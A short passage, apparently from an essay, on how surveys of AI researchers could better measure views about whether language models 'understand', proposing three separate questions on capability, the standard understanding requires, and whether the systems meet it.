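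The Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by asking when AI could do particular tasks as well as a professional, which makes their figures easier to compare. But a person could expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still deny that it would understand the discovery. A pollster studying understanding would need to ask at least three questions: what the system can do, what understanding the subject requires, and whether the system meets that standard. If the 480 researchers surveyed in 2022 had answered the second question, we could tell whether the two halves disagreed about language models or about the meaning of "understand".
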